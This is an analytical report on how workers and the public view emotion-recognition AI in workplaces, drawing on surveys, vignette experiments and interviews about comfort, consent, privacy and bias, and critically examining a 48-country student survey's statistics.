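British evidence is less direct. *On manipulation by emotional AI* reports on ten focus groups, with 46 people in total, and a representative survey of 2,068 UK adults about ten uses of emotion AI. The groups discussed workplaces among other settings, but the fear of manipulation came up repeatedly about social media and about toys that respond to a child's face and voice. Large majorities in the survey shared both fears. These findings give no British figure to compare with Pew's 70%, but they suggest that people's worries depend on the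 setting. On social media, people fear that a company will use their feelings to change what they think, whereas Pew's respondents expected employers to watch workers, misread them and misuse the data.

A later American survey, co-authored by Alexis Shore Ingber, compared opinions of emotion AI across many settings. The researchers found enough discomfort to call for US regulation of emotion data, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Feeling unheard marginalized voices ring out against emotion AI*. People of colour were generally more comfortable than white people in most settings, but job interviews were one of the few exceptions.

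### What moves the answer

Polls show that people accept some uses more than others, but Pew's questions differ in too many ways to show which details matter. In *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*, Roemmich and Andalibi tested the effect of such details with a vignette experiment. They recruited two samples through Prolific between October 2021 and February 2022. The first had 300 people and matched the US population by sex, age and race. The second had 385 people and consisted of people of colour, people with experience of mental illness, and people of minority genders.

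Each person rated 56 scenarios in which a computer program automatically detected their emotional states from records of their daily activities and device use. The scenarios combined two settings (an employer or a healthcare provider), two inputs (speech and text, or images and video of the face) and fourteen purposes. Respondents used a slider from 0 ("very uncomfortable") to 100 ("very comfortable"). A pilot with 25 people suggested that respondents were judging software that infers emotions rather than monitoring in general, so this is better evidence on emotion AI than most surveys about AI at work.

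(The written comments that Corvite and colleagues analysed appear to come from the same survey. Agreement between the two papers is therefore not independent confirmation.)

Comfort with the workplace scenarios averaged 32.5 in both samples. This is a position on the slider, not the percentage of people who accepted the technology. Ratings varied widely, with a standard deviation of more than 32 points. Because the scale stops at 0, this average and spread suggest that many ratings were near the bottom while others were well above the middle. Around 70% of the variation came from differences between people, and the rest from differences in how each person rated the various scenarios.

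The purpose made a clear but modest difference. The researchers compared thirteen purposes with a fourteenth, giving the employer "data-driven insights" into employees' wellbeing. This table shows how many points each one added to comfort or took away from it at work:

| Purpose | Representative sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Infer whether employees may harm others | +6.39* | +7.03* |
| Share data with academics studying mental health | +4.18* | +1.26 |
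| Infer whether employees may harm themselves | +3.20* | +2.60* |
| Infer mental health for groups only | +2.63* | +2.16* |
| Identify who needs support, to plan resources | +2.15* | +3.78* |
| Develop a therapy chatbot | +1.68 | +1.92* |
| Send automated wellbeing support | +1.66 | +1.85* |
| Avoid the subjectivity of surveys or observation | +0.57 | −1.39 |
| Diagnose neurological disorders early | +0.55 | −1.70 |
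| Alert the employer when someone may need support | +0.28 | −0.05 |
| Assess work performance | −0.88 | −2.55* |
| Diagnose mental illness early | −1.32 | −2.49* |
| Infer each individual's mental health | −3.48* | −3.70* |

An asterisk marks effects that the researchers found statistically significant at the 5% level.

In the representative sample, combining these effects with the overall average gives a score of about 38 out of 100 for the best-liked purpose, detecting a risk of harm to others, and about 28 for the least-liked, inferring an individual's mental health. People judged safety and group-level support less harshly than diagnosis, but on average they were uncomfortable with every purpose.

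Promising to infer employees' mental health only for groups, rather than for individuals, raised comfort by about six points in each sample.

Respondents in the representative sample rated assessing work performance nearly the same as wellbeing insights, although it seems a much more threatening use. Perhaps they assumed that an employer with wellbeing data would use it to judge them anyway. Many may also have rated the wellbeing scenario near zero already, which left little room to rate performance assessment lower. That would make the differences between purposes look smaller than they are.

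If emotion-reading AI were used to prevent violence at work, the most popular purpose, an even larger share of its flags would be false alarms than in a search for distressed workers, because violence is much rarer than distress. A false alarm would also do more damage, because it would mark a harmless worker as dangerous. Roemmich and Andalibi report that respondents' comments showed some awareness of this. People saw the value of preventing violence, but worried that the readings would be wrong or that employers would reuse them for something else.

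The experiment probably makes emotion AI look somewhat more acceptable than it would be in practice. Most of the purposes imply a benefit to workers, as Roemmich and Andalibi acknowledge, and none mentions discipline or dismissal. Employers might also announce one purpose and later add another, which the scenarios didn't cover.

### Faces or voices?

People disliked the analysis of faces more than the analysis of speech and text. In the regression results for work, speech and text scored 2.69 points higher than images and video in the representative sample and 4.25 points higher in the second sample. The preference also appeared in healthcare. One sentence in the paper's introduction has the preference backwards, but a section heading in *Reshaping Privacy Norms in the Age of Emotion AI* (Roemmich, 2025), which includes the study as a chapter, matches the regression results for both workers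 and patients.

The difference is too small to make voice analysis popular. Even with the preferred input and the best-liked purpose, average comfort at work would be about 39. The scenarios also combined what people say or write with how they say it, so respondents couldn't accept software that scans the wording of a work email but reject software that analyses their tone of voice. The preference therefore can't show how call-centre agents would feel about software that scores their tone.

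### Who gets the result

Comfort depended more on whether an employer or a healthcare provider used the AI than on the purpose or the input. Average comfort in the representative sample was 49.7 in healthcare, 17 points higher than at work, and the second sample showed the same gap. The respondents, inputs and list of purposes were the same in both settings. Even the least-liked healthcare purpose, developing a therapy chatbot, averages about 44 by the same calculation as before, which is higher than the best-liked purpose at work.

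The paper also gives "predicted comfort" scores that seem to show the reverse, with patients less comfortable than workers. Each score adds the effect of a purpose to the regression's intercept, so it describes an imaginary respondent who scores zero on every belief in the model, including trust in the institution and the sensitivity of emotional information. Few real people are like that, so the plain averages are the better guide.

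The 17 points can't all be due to who receives the information. A doctor has a duty of confidentiality and is supposed to ask how patients feel, while an employer can fire people. Switching from one to the other also changes the relationship, the purpose of the conversation and the possible consequences.

Two of the workplace scenarios come closer to isolating the effect of who receives the data. In one, the program notices that an employee may need emotional support and responds with something like wellbeing tips. In the other, it alerts the employer. The first scored 1.4 points higher in the representative sample, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Distinguishing Emotion AI* (Ingber et al., 2025) addresses the question more directly and lists the recipients of emotion data, the input data and people's own identities among the factors that shape people's perceptions.

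Sharing data with more recipients doesn't always reduce comfort. In the representative sample, sharing workers' data with academic researchers raised comfort by about four points compared with using it to give the employer insights into wellbeing. In healthcare, sharing data with researchers lowered comfort by about two and a half points. This may be because patients expect doctors to keep their information private, while workers trust researchers more than their boss.

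Trust in the employer was one of the strongest predictors of comfort in the study. In the representative sample, comfort rose by 0.54 points for each extra point of trust in how employers handle sensitive information, measured on a 100-point scale. Two people who differ by 20 points on trust would differ by about 11 points on comfort, slightly more than the gap between the best-liked and least-liked purposes. Comfort fell by 0.30 points for each extra point of perceived sensitivity. Roemmich adds that respondents sometimes rated emotional information as more sensitive than biometric data, genetic data or union membership, which often have special legal protection.

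These are correlations, and respondents answered the trust questions after rating the scenarios. Rejecting 28 kinds of emotion AI at work may have left some of them feeling less trusting of employers. An employer also can't tell from this result whether a campaign to build trust would make staff more comfortable, since trust may reflect years of experience with how a company treats people.

### Does consent make a difference?

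The vignettes can't be used to tell how consent affects acceptance, because they all included it. The researchers told respondents to assume that they had agreed to the recording, for example on an employee consent form. They also told them to assume that the employer would keep the information for as long as the law allowed and share it with nobody, except where the scenario described sharing.

The low average therefore measures comfort with emotion AI that workers have agreed to, at least on paper. Comfort with secret monitoring would presumably be lower. People might have been more comfortable, though, if the employer deleted the data after a week instead of storing it indefinitely.

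Consent at work can also mean very different things. In the sense the vignettes used, it includes both a worker who signs a form on the first day because the job depends on it and one who can switch the software off at any time without anyone noticing. Roemmich and Andalibi suspect that doubts about whether workers can really refuse may have lowered the ratings. To test this, researchers would have to vary what happens to people who refuse, as well as whether anyone asks them.

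### An optional tool for meetings

Behn, Leyer and Iren (2024), in *Employees’ acceptance of AI-based emotion analytics from speech on a group level*, surveyed a total of 470 German employees in 2021 and 2023 about software that would analyse speech in video meetings and report emotions for the group as a whole. Nobody sold such a product at the time, so respondents were judging an idea.

The researchers treated acceptance as a choice between carrying on as before and using the new software. They studied what drove that choice with structural equation modelling, which estimates how attitudes are related when each is measured by several survey questions. People's attitude to the software and their perceptions of norms, efficacy and threats all predicted whether they intended to accept it. Privacy concerns were a reason to reject it only in 2023.

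This tells us what separates people who would accept the tool from those who wouldn't, which is different from how many would accept it. Suppose 20 out of 100 employees like the idea and intend to use the software, while the other 80 dislike it and don't. Attitude predicts intention perfectly, and acceptance is 20%. If 80 like it and 20 don't, attitude predicts intention just as well, but acceptance is 80%. (These numbers are invented.)

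In 2023, but not in 2021, German employees who were more worried about privacy were detectably less willing to accept the tool. This doesn't necessarily mean that employees became more worried between the two surveys. Publicity about AI in between may have made the risk seem more real to those who were already worried. The pandemic may also have played a part, because many people spent their working days on video calls in 2021 and may have wanted help badly enough to overlook their concerns. But a predictor can be statistically significant in one survey and not in another without much having changed, so two surveys are weak evidence of a trend.

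The American vignettes offer some support for the earlier finding. In data Roemmich and Andalibi collected in late 2021 and early 2022, trust in employers and the perceived sensitivity of emotional information affected comfort with emotion AI at work, but general privacy concerns had no detectable effect. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the questions differed from those in the German study and the model already included trust.

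### Why the two kinds of study can disagree

A study like the one by Behn and colleagues can find much more acceptance than Pew did without either being wrong. Pew asked whether employers should be allowed to use the technology on workers in general, while a study of intentions measures whether people would use it themselves. Someone can look forward to using a tool in their own meetings and still oppose letting every employer read workers' faces.

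Respondents' roles also differ. In the German study, employees were potential users of software that would help with the difficulty of telling how colleagues feel on a video call. In Pew's question, the employer does the analysing and the worker gets no stated benefit. People who dislike an optional tool can also imagine declining it, so they have less reason to object to its existence.

A group-level tool that reports only that a meeting of 30 people has become tense doesn't obviously expose any one of them. The six-point difference between group and individual readings in the American vignettes suggests that this matters, though it wouldn't be enough to turn general discomfort into general acceptance. Using voice instead of video might add a few more points.

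Making the tool optional and reporting only group readings both protect workers less in a real office than in a questionnaire. If a manager asks the whole team to turn on the meeting software, the one person who refuses is easy to spot, so a tool that is officially optional becomes hard to decline. Group readings protect people only when the group is large enough. In a meeting of three, a sudden rise in anger could have come from only a few people, and the manager may remember who was talking.

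## Which workers object most, and what reasons do they give?

Trust in the employer predicts comfort with emotion AI at work more reliably than race, gender, education or mental health. Most differences between groups of workers are a few points on a 100-point scale. Some of the workers with the most reason to fear being misread are more comfortable than average with the software.

### Which groups are less comfortable?

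Andalibi and Ingber asked nearly 600 people in the United States about emotion AI in eleven settings, including the workplace, job interviews, healthcare, border control and children's toys. Comfort was low in all eleven, even in healthcare, where it was highest. *Feeling unheard* (2025), a summary from the University of Michigan School of Information, lists job interviews, social media and consumer research among the settings that caused particular unease. People were somewhat more comfortable with software that detects happiness or surprise.

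According to the summary, marginalised communities, "such as minorities and individuals with disabilities", were significantly less comfortable with emotion AI, but people of colour were generally more comfortable with it than white people, except in public spaces and job interviews. These findings seem to conflict, but both can be true if the minorities in the first are mostly gender minorities, such as transgender and non-binary people.

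That is an inference, but other results support it. Haimson, Mayworm, Ingber and Andalibi surveyed more than 700 people in the US about AI in general, and UMSI reports that transgender, non-binary and disabled people viewed it more negatively than others did. Haimson told UMSI that people who are wary of AI have often dealt with systems that misidentified, excluded or harmed them.

The vignette experiment by Roemmich and Andalibi shows how large such differences are when the question is about emotion AI at work. This table shows how many points higher or lower each group rated its comfort than the comparison group did, with the other factors in the model held constant:

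| Group | Compared with | Representative sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | White | +5.64 | +7.38* |
| Asian | White | −3.15 | −8.05* |
| Latine | White | +8.27 | +4.45 |
| Women | Men | −2.99 | −0.06 |
| Transgender or non-binary | Men | −0.63 | −4.63 |
| In treatment for mental illness | No mental illness | +6.47* | −0.79 |
| Past or untreated mental illness | No mental illness | −3.67 | +2.17 |
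| No bachelor's degree | Bachelor's degree or higher | +0.14 | +6.16* |

An asterisk again marks statistical significance at the 5% level. The researchers made 18 demographic comparisons for the workplace across the two samples, so they could expect about one to reach that level by chance.

"People of colour" is a poor category for this question. In the second sample, Black respondents were about 15 points more comfortable than Asian respondents, with white respondents in between. A survey that combines Black and Asian respondents could find them more or less comfortable than white respondents, depending on how many of each it recruited.

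Black respondents' greater comfort with emotion AI is the most consistent demographic result. It appears in both samples for both work and healthcare, although the smaller of the two workplace figures could be due to chance. The result for people in treatment for mental illness is inconsistent, positive in one sample and close to zero in the other. The representative sample included only six transgender and non-binary people, too few for their figure to mean much. In the second sample, which had 44, they rated emotion AI in healthcare about 15 points lower than men did, the largest demographic gap in either setting.

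The model also held trust constant, so it compared Black and white respondents who trusted employers equally. A group can therefore look more comfortable in the table without being more comfortable in an actual workplace. For example, if Black workers trusted their employers 10 points less than white workers on average (an invented figure), the lower trust would reduce their predicted comfort by 5.4 points, because each point of trust went with 0.54 points of comfort in the representative sample. That would cancel almost all of the 5.64-point difference.

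The simple averages don't have this problem. They were almost identical in the two samples, even though the researchers recruited the second entirely from groups at greater risk of harm. Being in such a group doesn't by itself seem to make people less comfortable.

### Gender, age, income and rank

In many surveys, women are more negative than men about AI. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of the metaphors Americans use for AI, found that women trusted it less and were less willing to adopt it, which matches earlier research. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Borwein and colleagues that found differences between men and women in attitudes to automation and AI at work. But for emotion AI at work, the table shows a gap of three points in one sample and none in the other. Perhaps men dislike having their feelings read so much that the usual gap closes.

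Studies disagree about how age affects attitudes even to AI in general. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* cites a 2020 finding by Zhang and Dafoe that older Americans were less supportive of developing AI, but *From tools to thieves* found that older people trusted AI more and were more willing to adopt it. These results may both be right, because supporting a technology's development isn't the same as trusting it, and AI changed a lot between the two studies. *From tools to thieves* also found more trust among non-white participants, especially Black participants, although earlier work had found no difference by race.

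Roemmich and Andalibi tested which variables improved the fit of their models and left age, employment status and perceived social status out of the final versions, which suggests that none of the three added much. Their closest measure to income was social status, which respondents rated on a ladder from 1 to 10. The data don't show more worry among low-paid workers who can't afford to quit, though these workers have an obvious reason for it.

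Zhang and Dafoe also found that people who were familiar with AI supported it more. Experience of emotion AI at work may not have the same effect. In the interviews by Roemmich and colleagues, the six workers who knew their employer used it raised largely the same concerns as the nine who had to imagine it. Six people are too few to settle the question, and these workers hadn't chosen the software, whereas people who are familiar with AI have often sought it out.

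There is even less evidence on managers. One of the 15 interviewees, an audit manager, expected emotion AI to benefit her organisation by giving managers information they could use to justify employment decisions. A team lead in manufacturing thought that detecting tiredness could prevent accidents around dangerous machinery, but she most feared that the software would misread her own face. Many managers are in her position, since they would see their team's scores and their own scores would go to someone above them.

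### Do marginalised workers see fewer benefits?

About 32% of the people surveyed by Corvite and colleagues saw no benefit to themselves from emotion AI at work, and 71.7% of that group had a marginalised identity (by race, gender identity or experience of mental illness). This does not show that marginalised workers object more, because the researchers deliberately recruited extra people with these identities, who would therefore make up most of almost any subset of respondents.

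The vignette ratings come from the same survey, and their sample counts allow a rough estimate of how many to expect. Of the 300 people in the representative sample, 197 were white and 183 reported no mental illness. If race and mental illness were unrelated, about 120 people would be both white and free of mental illness:

300 × (197 / 300) × (183 / 300) ≈ 120

That is 40% of the sample, so 60% had a marginalised identity (ignoring a handful of transgender and non-binary people). Corvite and colleagues analysed answers from 289 people in the representative sample, and at that rate about 173 of them would have a marginalised identity. Adding the 106 extra recruits brings the total to about 279 of 395, or 71%.

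Among people who saw no benefit, the share who were marginalised was almost exactly what it would be if identity made no difference. Marginalised respondents made up 82.6% of those who hoped for more support with their health. They may have been more likely than others to see that benefit, which makes sense because many of them had lived with mental illness.

### What people wrote

Two coders sorted the written answers that Corvite and colleagues collected into themes:

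| | Theme | Share of respondents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | More support, or more awareness of one's health | 30.6 |
| Benefit | Earlier detection of a health condition | 15.9 |
| Benefit | Better management of performance and workload | 15.4 |
| Benefit | A safer workplace | 10.9 |
| Benefit | Less stigma around mental health | 5.0 |
| Benefit | Less biased decisions | 3.0 |
| Concern | Loss of privacy | 50.9 |
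| Concern | Wrong inferences | 36.0 |
| Concern | Unjust decisions about jobs, promotions or benefits | 33.4 |
| Concern | Feelings are none of the employer's business | 20.0 |
| Concern | More power for employers | 19.7 |
| Concern | Bias and discrimination | 15.9 |
| Concern | Worse performance at work | 8.1 |
| Concern | More stigma around mental health | 2.3 |

These are the shares of people who raised each point unprompted, and many others might have agreed if asked about it. For example, only 3% mentioned less biased decisions, but when Pew asked Americans directly, 47% thought AI would treat job applicants more equally than humans do.

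Respondents had just rated workplace scenarios that mostly implied a benefit, so the question order should have favoured the benefits. Even so, half raised privacy when they had to come up with concerns themselves.

The 15 interviews give more detail about the objections. Roemmich and colleagues recruited people who knew that their employer monitored them in some way, rather than advertising for people with views on emotion AI. They also avoided the words "AI", "surveillance" and "mental health" unless the worker used them first. But Andalibi co-wrote both of these studies, as well as the vignette experiment and the survey of eleven settings, so independent teams should check whether they hear the same reasons.

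### Losing control over what the employer knows

Roemmich and colleagues use the term "emotional privacy" for privacy over one's own emotions. The workers they interviewed accepted that employers could care about how they came across, since a customer service agent has to sound polite. But they objected to software that tries to detect what workers actually feel.

One of them, a social worker, compared emotion AI with staff surveys. She didn't mind her employer asking how she felt, because she could decide whether to answer. Software that inferred the answer from her writing or body would take that decision away. A teacher objected even to software that would show she was happy and enjoying her work, because she didn't think anyone needed to know that either. The argument that people with nothing to hide have nothing to fear doesn't answer her objection, since she wasn't trying to hide unhappiness.

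The researchers connect this objection to contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that each setting has norms about who should learn what, and that breaking those norms violates privacy. A worker may tell a colleague about a divorce and still feel wronged if it appears in a personnel file. Similarly, the workers thought that showing their feelings to a friend at the next desk didn't entitle their employer to a record of them.

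(Corvite and colleagues report that only 36.7% of the people who raised privacy had a marginalised identity, against more than 60% for every other theme. If that's right, privacy mainly worries people outside these groups. But it would mean that about 127 such people raised it, and by the estimate above there were only about 116 in the whole survey, so the figure may be a misprint.)

More accurate software would make this problem worse, because the employer would learn more. Deleting the data quickly or restricting access would limit how far the information spreads, but the employer would still have obtained it without asking. Reporting only group averages works better when the group is large. Showing the result only to the worker would answer most of the objection, as long as the employer really can't see it.

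Even then, some people wouldn't want it. One survey respondent worried that software could draw her attention to feelings she hadn't been thinking about, at a bad moment in the working day. Another wrote that knowing she was being analysed would itself harm her mental health.

### The extra work of looking right

The sociologist Arlie Hochschild introduced the term "emotional labour" in 1983 for managing the feelings one shows because the job requires it. Emotion AI can add to this work by monitoring it constantly. A supervisor might listen to a few of a call-centre agent's calls each month, so the agent can relax a little on the others, whereas software can score every call.

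One customer service representative told Roemmich and colleagues that she got a message to smile more when the system rated her as not perky enough. She said being subject to the software drained her. A teacher whose employer analysed her face and voice during remote lessons learned to control her expressions and lower her tone. She did this partly because the job required it and partly to protect herself, since she disagreed with an automated lesson plan and didn't want her face to show it.

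The teacher said her employer also used the readings to tell staff how they should feel about their lesson plans, and warned them that they might not be rehired if they didn't express themselves the right way.

In a survey by Corvite and colleagues, about 8% of respondents said they would change how they behaved or felt at work to suit the software. One woman said she would fake a smile to hide her mental state from her employer. A disabled respondent expected to spend a huge amount of energy masking (imitating behaviour that other people consider normal), even when alone in the office. They thought this would leave them distracted and unproductive, and that the software would flag them anyway if their masking lapsed.

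Masking could also make a wellbeing tool useless for finding the people who need help. Workers who most fear their employer have the strongest reason to look cheerful, so the software might classify them as fine while the effort of looking cheerful exhausts them.

Better accuracy doesn't solve this either. If workers can fool the software, they have to keep up the act whenever they're monitored, but if it's accurate enough to detect what they feel, a polite smile no longer protects them. An employer could promise not to use the readings in performance reviews, but workers would keep up the act unless they believed the promise.

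Corvite and colleagues expect the burden to be heaviest for people who already do more emotional labour, including service workers, women, autistic people and racial minorities. This is plausible, though their survey didn't measure emotional labour.

### Being misread and having to explain

Some workers expect software to misread them the way people do. The team lead in manufacturing said she didn't have the friendliest face, and that people thought she was upset when she was perfectly happy. One man surveyed by Corvite and colleagues worried that an employer might think someone was suicidal because of a strange expression. Another respondent imagined ending up in a psychiatric ward because of a computer's mistake.

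The software can also identify an emotion correctly and still mislead the employer about its cause. An insurance claims adjuster told Roemmich and colleagues that he might be upset at work for reasons unrelated to his job, such as bad news about a relative or a favourite television character leaving a show. The team lead raised a similar problem with predictions, since a person can be furious without intending to hurt anyone.

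One of the call-centre workers said a colleague's performance review, which combined emotion readings from video with other data, suggested that the colleague was dissatisfied with the job. Management then began to doubt whether the colleague could do it well. Even if the dissatisfaction was real, it didn't show that the colleague was bad at the work.

An accurate reading would remove the fear of the first kind of error, but it wouldn't tell a manager why someone was upset or what they would do next. The usual safeguards are having a human check each reading and letting the worker challenge it. Both may help, but a claim about one's own feelings is unusually hard to challenge. A worker whom the software has marked as hostile can usually only explain how they really felt and why, whereas one accused of arriving late can point to a door log.

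Workers who have the right to explain a reading may have to reveal exactly what they wanted to keep private, and the explanation can still fail to save their jobs. A healthcare aide told Roemmich and colleagues about a pregnant coworker whose employer became concerned about her negative emotions and lack of warmth towards patients. The coworker hadn't told the employer she was pregnant, but felt forced to do so to explain the readings. The employer eventually told her to improve or quit. She tried to improve, then left. This account is second-hand, and the employer might tell it differently.

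### Stigma, and the hope of support

The readings that could most help a worker can also be the most harmful. If software correctly detects depression, a good employer might reduce the person's workload, but a bad one might pass them over for promotion. Respondents in the survey by Corvite and colleagues expected both outcomes.

A respondent with several health conditions thought employers could use the readings to fire people with mental health problems, hold back their pay rises or force them onto unpaid leave. A Black woman with several mental health conditions noted that discrimination still happens even though it's illegal. She said she couldn't risk it and would rather leave mental health to medical professionals. More accurate readings would increase the risk of discrimination, since employers could more reliably identify the people they wanted to avoid.

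Bias can add to the harm, because some people may be more easily labeled than others. One transgender respondent asked who decides which expressions look violent. Another respondent, who has a felony conviction, feared that software would wrongly label her dangerous and keep her out of work. She also thought the software might help her, because an employer who knew she was struggling might feel obliged to offer support.

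Other people also thought the software could help by revealing things they found hard to bring up. A worker with a mental health condition thought it could help people get care without having to ask for it openly. One full-time employee hoped it would alert his employer when he was burnt out and overloaded. A transgender woman thought it might make decisions more objective by avoiding employers' biases.

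These hopes are a good reason not to treat every respondent as an opponent. They differ in who would need to see the information. A respondent with obsessive-compulsive disorder wanted to be warned of a relapse before noticing it, in order to act sooner. That would require an accurate tool, but the employer wouldn't need to see the result. The overloaded man needed his employer to know, because only the employer could change his workload.

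In the second case, the worker could also just tell the employer, so software helps only if speaking up is harder than being detected, as it clearly is for some people. But workers often keep quiet about their mental health because they fear what the employer will do, and being detected by software doesn't remove that fear. Confidentiality rules and anti-discrimination law could make disclosure safer, with or without emotion AI.

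The hope that emotion-reading AI will make managers less biased depends more directly on the software, which would have to read different groups' feelings equally well. There is little evidence that current products can do that. Managers would also have to apply the readings evenly, and a manager who sees the same anger score for two workers can still treat one as passionate and the other as a threat.

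### Why it is hard to say no

Consent would answer many of these objections if workers could refuse without being penalised. Only one of the six interviewees who knew that their employer used emotion AI said that the employer had asked for consent. He worked in a call centre, and he told Roemmich and colleagues that everyone had to sign the form to keep their job and that a co-worker had to leave because of it.

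Among the people surveyed by Corvite and colleagues, 3.5%, or about 14 people, said they would quit, turn down a job or withhold consent over emotion-reading AI. The survey asked about benefits and concerns, and these people volunteered what they would do, so others might also refuse. One of the 14 was retired, which made it easier to rule out working for a company that uses the technology. Corvite and colleagues point out that many workers can't afford to quit and that workers can't refuse software they don't know about.

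Emotion AI may also make it harder for workers to object together. The call-centre worker said his colleagues complained about the software all the time, but only in person, so that the company wouldn't have a record. Their boss sometimes overheard them and stayed neutral. Two of the workers who had been subject to emotion AI said introducing it made staff feel their employer didn't trust them. That feeling could make staff less willing to cooperate with the software.

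A safeguard would have to protect workers who refuse the software, and a signed consent form doesn't. An employer could instead agree with a union on when to use the software.

Job applicants are in an even weaker position, because an applicant who refuses an interview usually gives up the job. Andalibi's article in Interactions describes interviews with 14 American job seekers whose hiring interviews had used emotion AI. They reported unfair inferences, loss of privacy and psychological harm. As with the interviews of workers, interviews with 14 applicants can show what kinds of harm they experience, but not how common those harms are.

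In the survey by Andalibi and Ingber, people of colour were more comfortable with emotion-reading AI except in job interviews, and the lack of power may help explain the exception. A manager who has worked with someone for years can ignore a reading that makes no sense, but a recruiter who has never met the applicant has much less to compare it with. The applicant may also never find out that the software scored them badly.

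In focus groups and interviews about AI hiring interviews, 19 disabled people objected that the systems treated non-disabled behaviour as the norm, gave applicants too little information about how they worked, and intruded on privacy. An applicant who stammers or avoids eye contact can either tell the employer about a disability before anyone has considered their application, or risk having the software wrongly label them as nervous.

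## What did the 48-country student survey find, and how far can it be trusted?

A survey of students at one Japanese university found that Japanese students worried less about AI in management than a few dozen European and North American students did. This finding is narrower than the claim drawn from the survey, that East Asians trust emotion AI at work more than Westerners do. None of the three questions used for the comparison mentioned emotions.

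### The students and the questions

In *Bosses without a heart*, Mantello, Ho and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,015 students from 48 countries, all at Ritsumeikan Asia Pacific University in Beppu. The researchers shared a survey link in 14 online classes between July and December 2020. According to a preprint of the paper, *My Boss the Computer* (Mantello, Ho and colleagues, 2021), they also recruited through a public Facebook group for the university's students. This is a convenience sample, so the results describe these students and may not apply to other people in their home countries.

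Each student's attitude score is the average of three answers on a five-point scale. In two questions, students said how much they agreed that a company manager should use "AI/smart algorithms" to measure employees' performance and to screen job applicants. In the third, they said how worried they were about protecting their autonomy at work as such software spreads. A higher score means less worry.

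By this measure, 52% of the students were worried, meaning they scored below the midpoint of 3. But few had strong views. About 81% scored at least 2 but less than 4, and only 12% scored below 2. The score averages three whole-number answers, so the highest "worried" score is 2.67. A student with that score would have counted as accepting if they had answered one question one point higher.

Mantello and colleagues also conclude that being managed by AI is the AI risk these students fear most. They base this on a different question, which asked students to pick their top three from nine ethical problems. The most popular choice, at 55%, was how machines affect "our behavior and interaction", ahead of security (48%) and unemployment (46%). But some who chose it may have been thinking of phones or companion robots rather than a manager's software.

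### How the model works

Students from different regions also differ in other ways that could affect their attitudes, such as what they study. To separate these influences, the researchers used a multilevel Bayesian model, which starts with a score for each region, then raises or lowers it according to each student's sex, income, subject, school year, religion and familiarity with AI.

Because the model is Bayesian, it produces a range of plausible values for each of these amounts. The researchers summarise the range by its mean and standard deviation (sd). If the model is right, the true value has roughly a 95% chance of being within two sds of the mean.

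"Multilevel" refers to how the model treats the regions. An average from a handful of students can be far off by chance, so the model pulls the starting scores of small regions towards the average of all regions, which statisticians call partial pooling. In an invented example, if 20 students from one region average 2.2 and 400 from another average 2.9, the model might raise the first figure to 2.4 and leave the second almost unchanged.

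The researchers compared several versions of the model. The one that included region and all the other factors was best at predicting the answers of students left out of the calculation, and it gave these results:

| Characteristic | Change in score | sd |
|---|---|---|
| One point more familiar with AI | +0.21 | 0.04 |
| Studies business, not social science | +0.13 | 0.06 |
| One step higher in income (low, middle, high) | +0.12 | 0.06 |
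| Male | +0.09 | 0.06 |
| One school year further on | +0.06 | 0.03 |
| Buddhist | −0.05 | 0.07 |
| Christian | −0.10 | 0.09 |
| Muslim | −0.16 | 0.10 |
| Very religious Buddhist (additional) | −0.15 | 0.19 |
| Very religious Christian (additional) | −0.05 | 0.17 |
| Very religious Muslim (additional) | −0.24 | 0.18 |

Familiarity has the clearest effect. Students who rated their own familiarity at 5, the maximum, scored about 0.84 points higher than otherwise similar students who rated it at 1. The researchers had expected the opposite, and suggest that students who think they know AI well may be unaware of its biases. It's also possible that people who like technology take more trouble to learn about it. The familiarity rating covers coding, smart cities and AI in general as well as emotion AI. The students gave it two years before ChatGPT came out, so the pattern may have changed.

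Men were less worried than women, with 44% scoring below 3 compared with 58% of women. The gap in the model is small and less certain, with about one chance in 15 that the true difference is zero or reversed. This is partly because men rated themselves as more familiar with AI, which the model counts separately.

The evidence on religion is weak. Every estimate for religion is within two standard deviations of zero, so the data are compatible with no effect. Only 81 students of any faith called themselves very religious, and the model divides most of them among three religions. The published paper gives two different figures for Muslim students, −0.10 and −0.16, although the preprint's results table has −0.16. Mantello and colleagues still count the hypothesis that religious students worry more as confirmed.

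### The regional gap

These are the starting scores for each region, from the table of results in the preprint by Mantello and colleagues:

| Region | Students | Starting score | sd |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Asia | 486 | 1.78 | 0.18 |
| Central Asia | 16 | 1.75 | 0.24 |
| Africa | 11 | 1.70 | 0.26 |
| Oceania | 10 | 1.70 | 0.26 |
| South-East Asia | 363 | 1.58 | 0.19 |
| North America | 17 | 1.53 | 0.24 |
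| South Asia | 89 | 1.51 | 0.20 |
| Europe | 20 | 1.36 | 0.26 |

A starting score isn't a typical student's score, because it leaves out everything in the previous table. Take a second-year East Asian woman with a middle income and no religion, who studies social science and rates her familiarity at 3. The model predicts:

1.78 + (0.21 × 3) + (0.12 × 2) + (0.06 × 2) = 2.77

The same student from Europe would score 2.35. Both scores are below 3, so the model predicts that the East Asian student would also be worried, but less so than the European student.

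In the table, South Asians start slightly below North Americans and South-East Asians barely above them, so there is no simple divide between Asia and the West. The contrast in the paper depends on comparing the highest region with the lowest.

The two sds in the table aren't enough to show how certain the 0.42 gap between East Asia and Europe is, because the two estimates share much of their uncertainty. If the model underestimates the effect of familiarity, for example, it will tend to overestimate every region's starting score, and errors like that cancel out when one region is subtracted from another. If the estimates were independent, the gap would have an sd of about 0.32, and zero would be well within the plausible range. The actual sd is probably smaller. The preprint plots the simulated values for East Asia against those for Europe, which is the information needed, but gives no range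 for the difference. The data and code are public, so anyone could calculate it.

### How many students "accept" it?

Mantello and colleagues also compare countries directly. They report that 63.62% of Japanese students, 56.32% of South Koreans and 41.77% of Chinese were accepting, while 75% of Europeans and North Americans were worried. The data are less precise than the decimals suggest. The 75% is 24 people out of 32, but the sample included 37 Europeans and North Americans, and the paper doesn't explain what happened to the other five. If all five were accepting, the worried share would be 65%.

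The researchers counted a score of exactly 3 as accepting, although they label it neutral on their own chart. That chart also shows how many students were in each band of scores, which makes it possible to separate the middle from the top:

| Students from | Number | Below 3 (%) | 3 to 3.5 (%) | Above 3.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 283 | 36 | 42 | 22 |
| South Korea | 87 | 44 | 45 | 11 |
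| China | 79 | 58 | 28 | 14 |
| Europe and North America | 32 | 75 | 25 | 0 |

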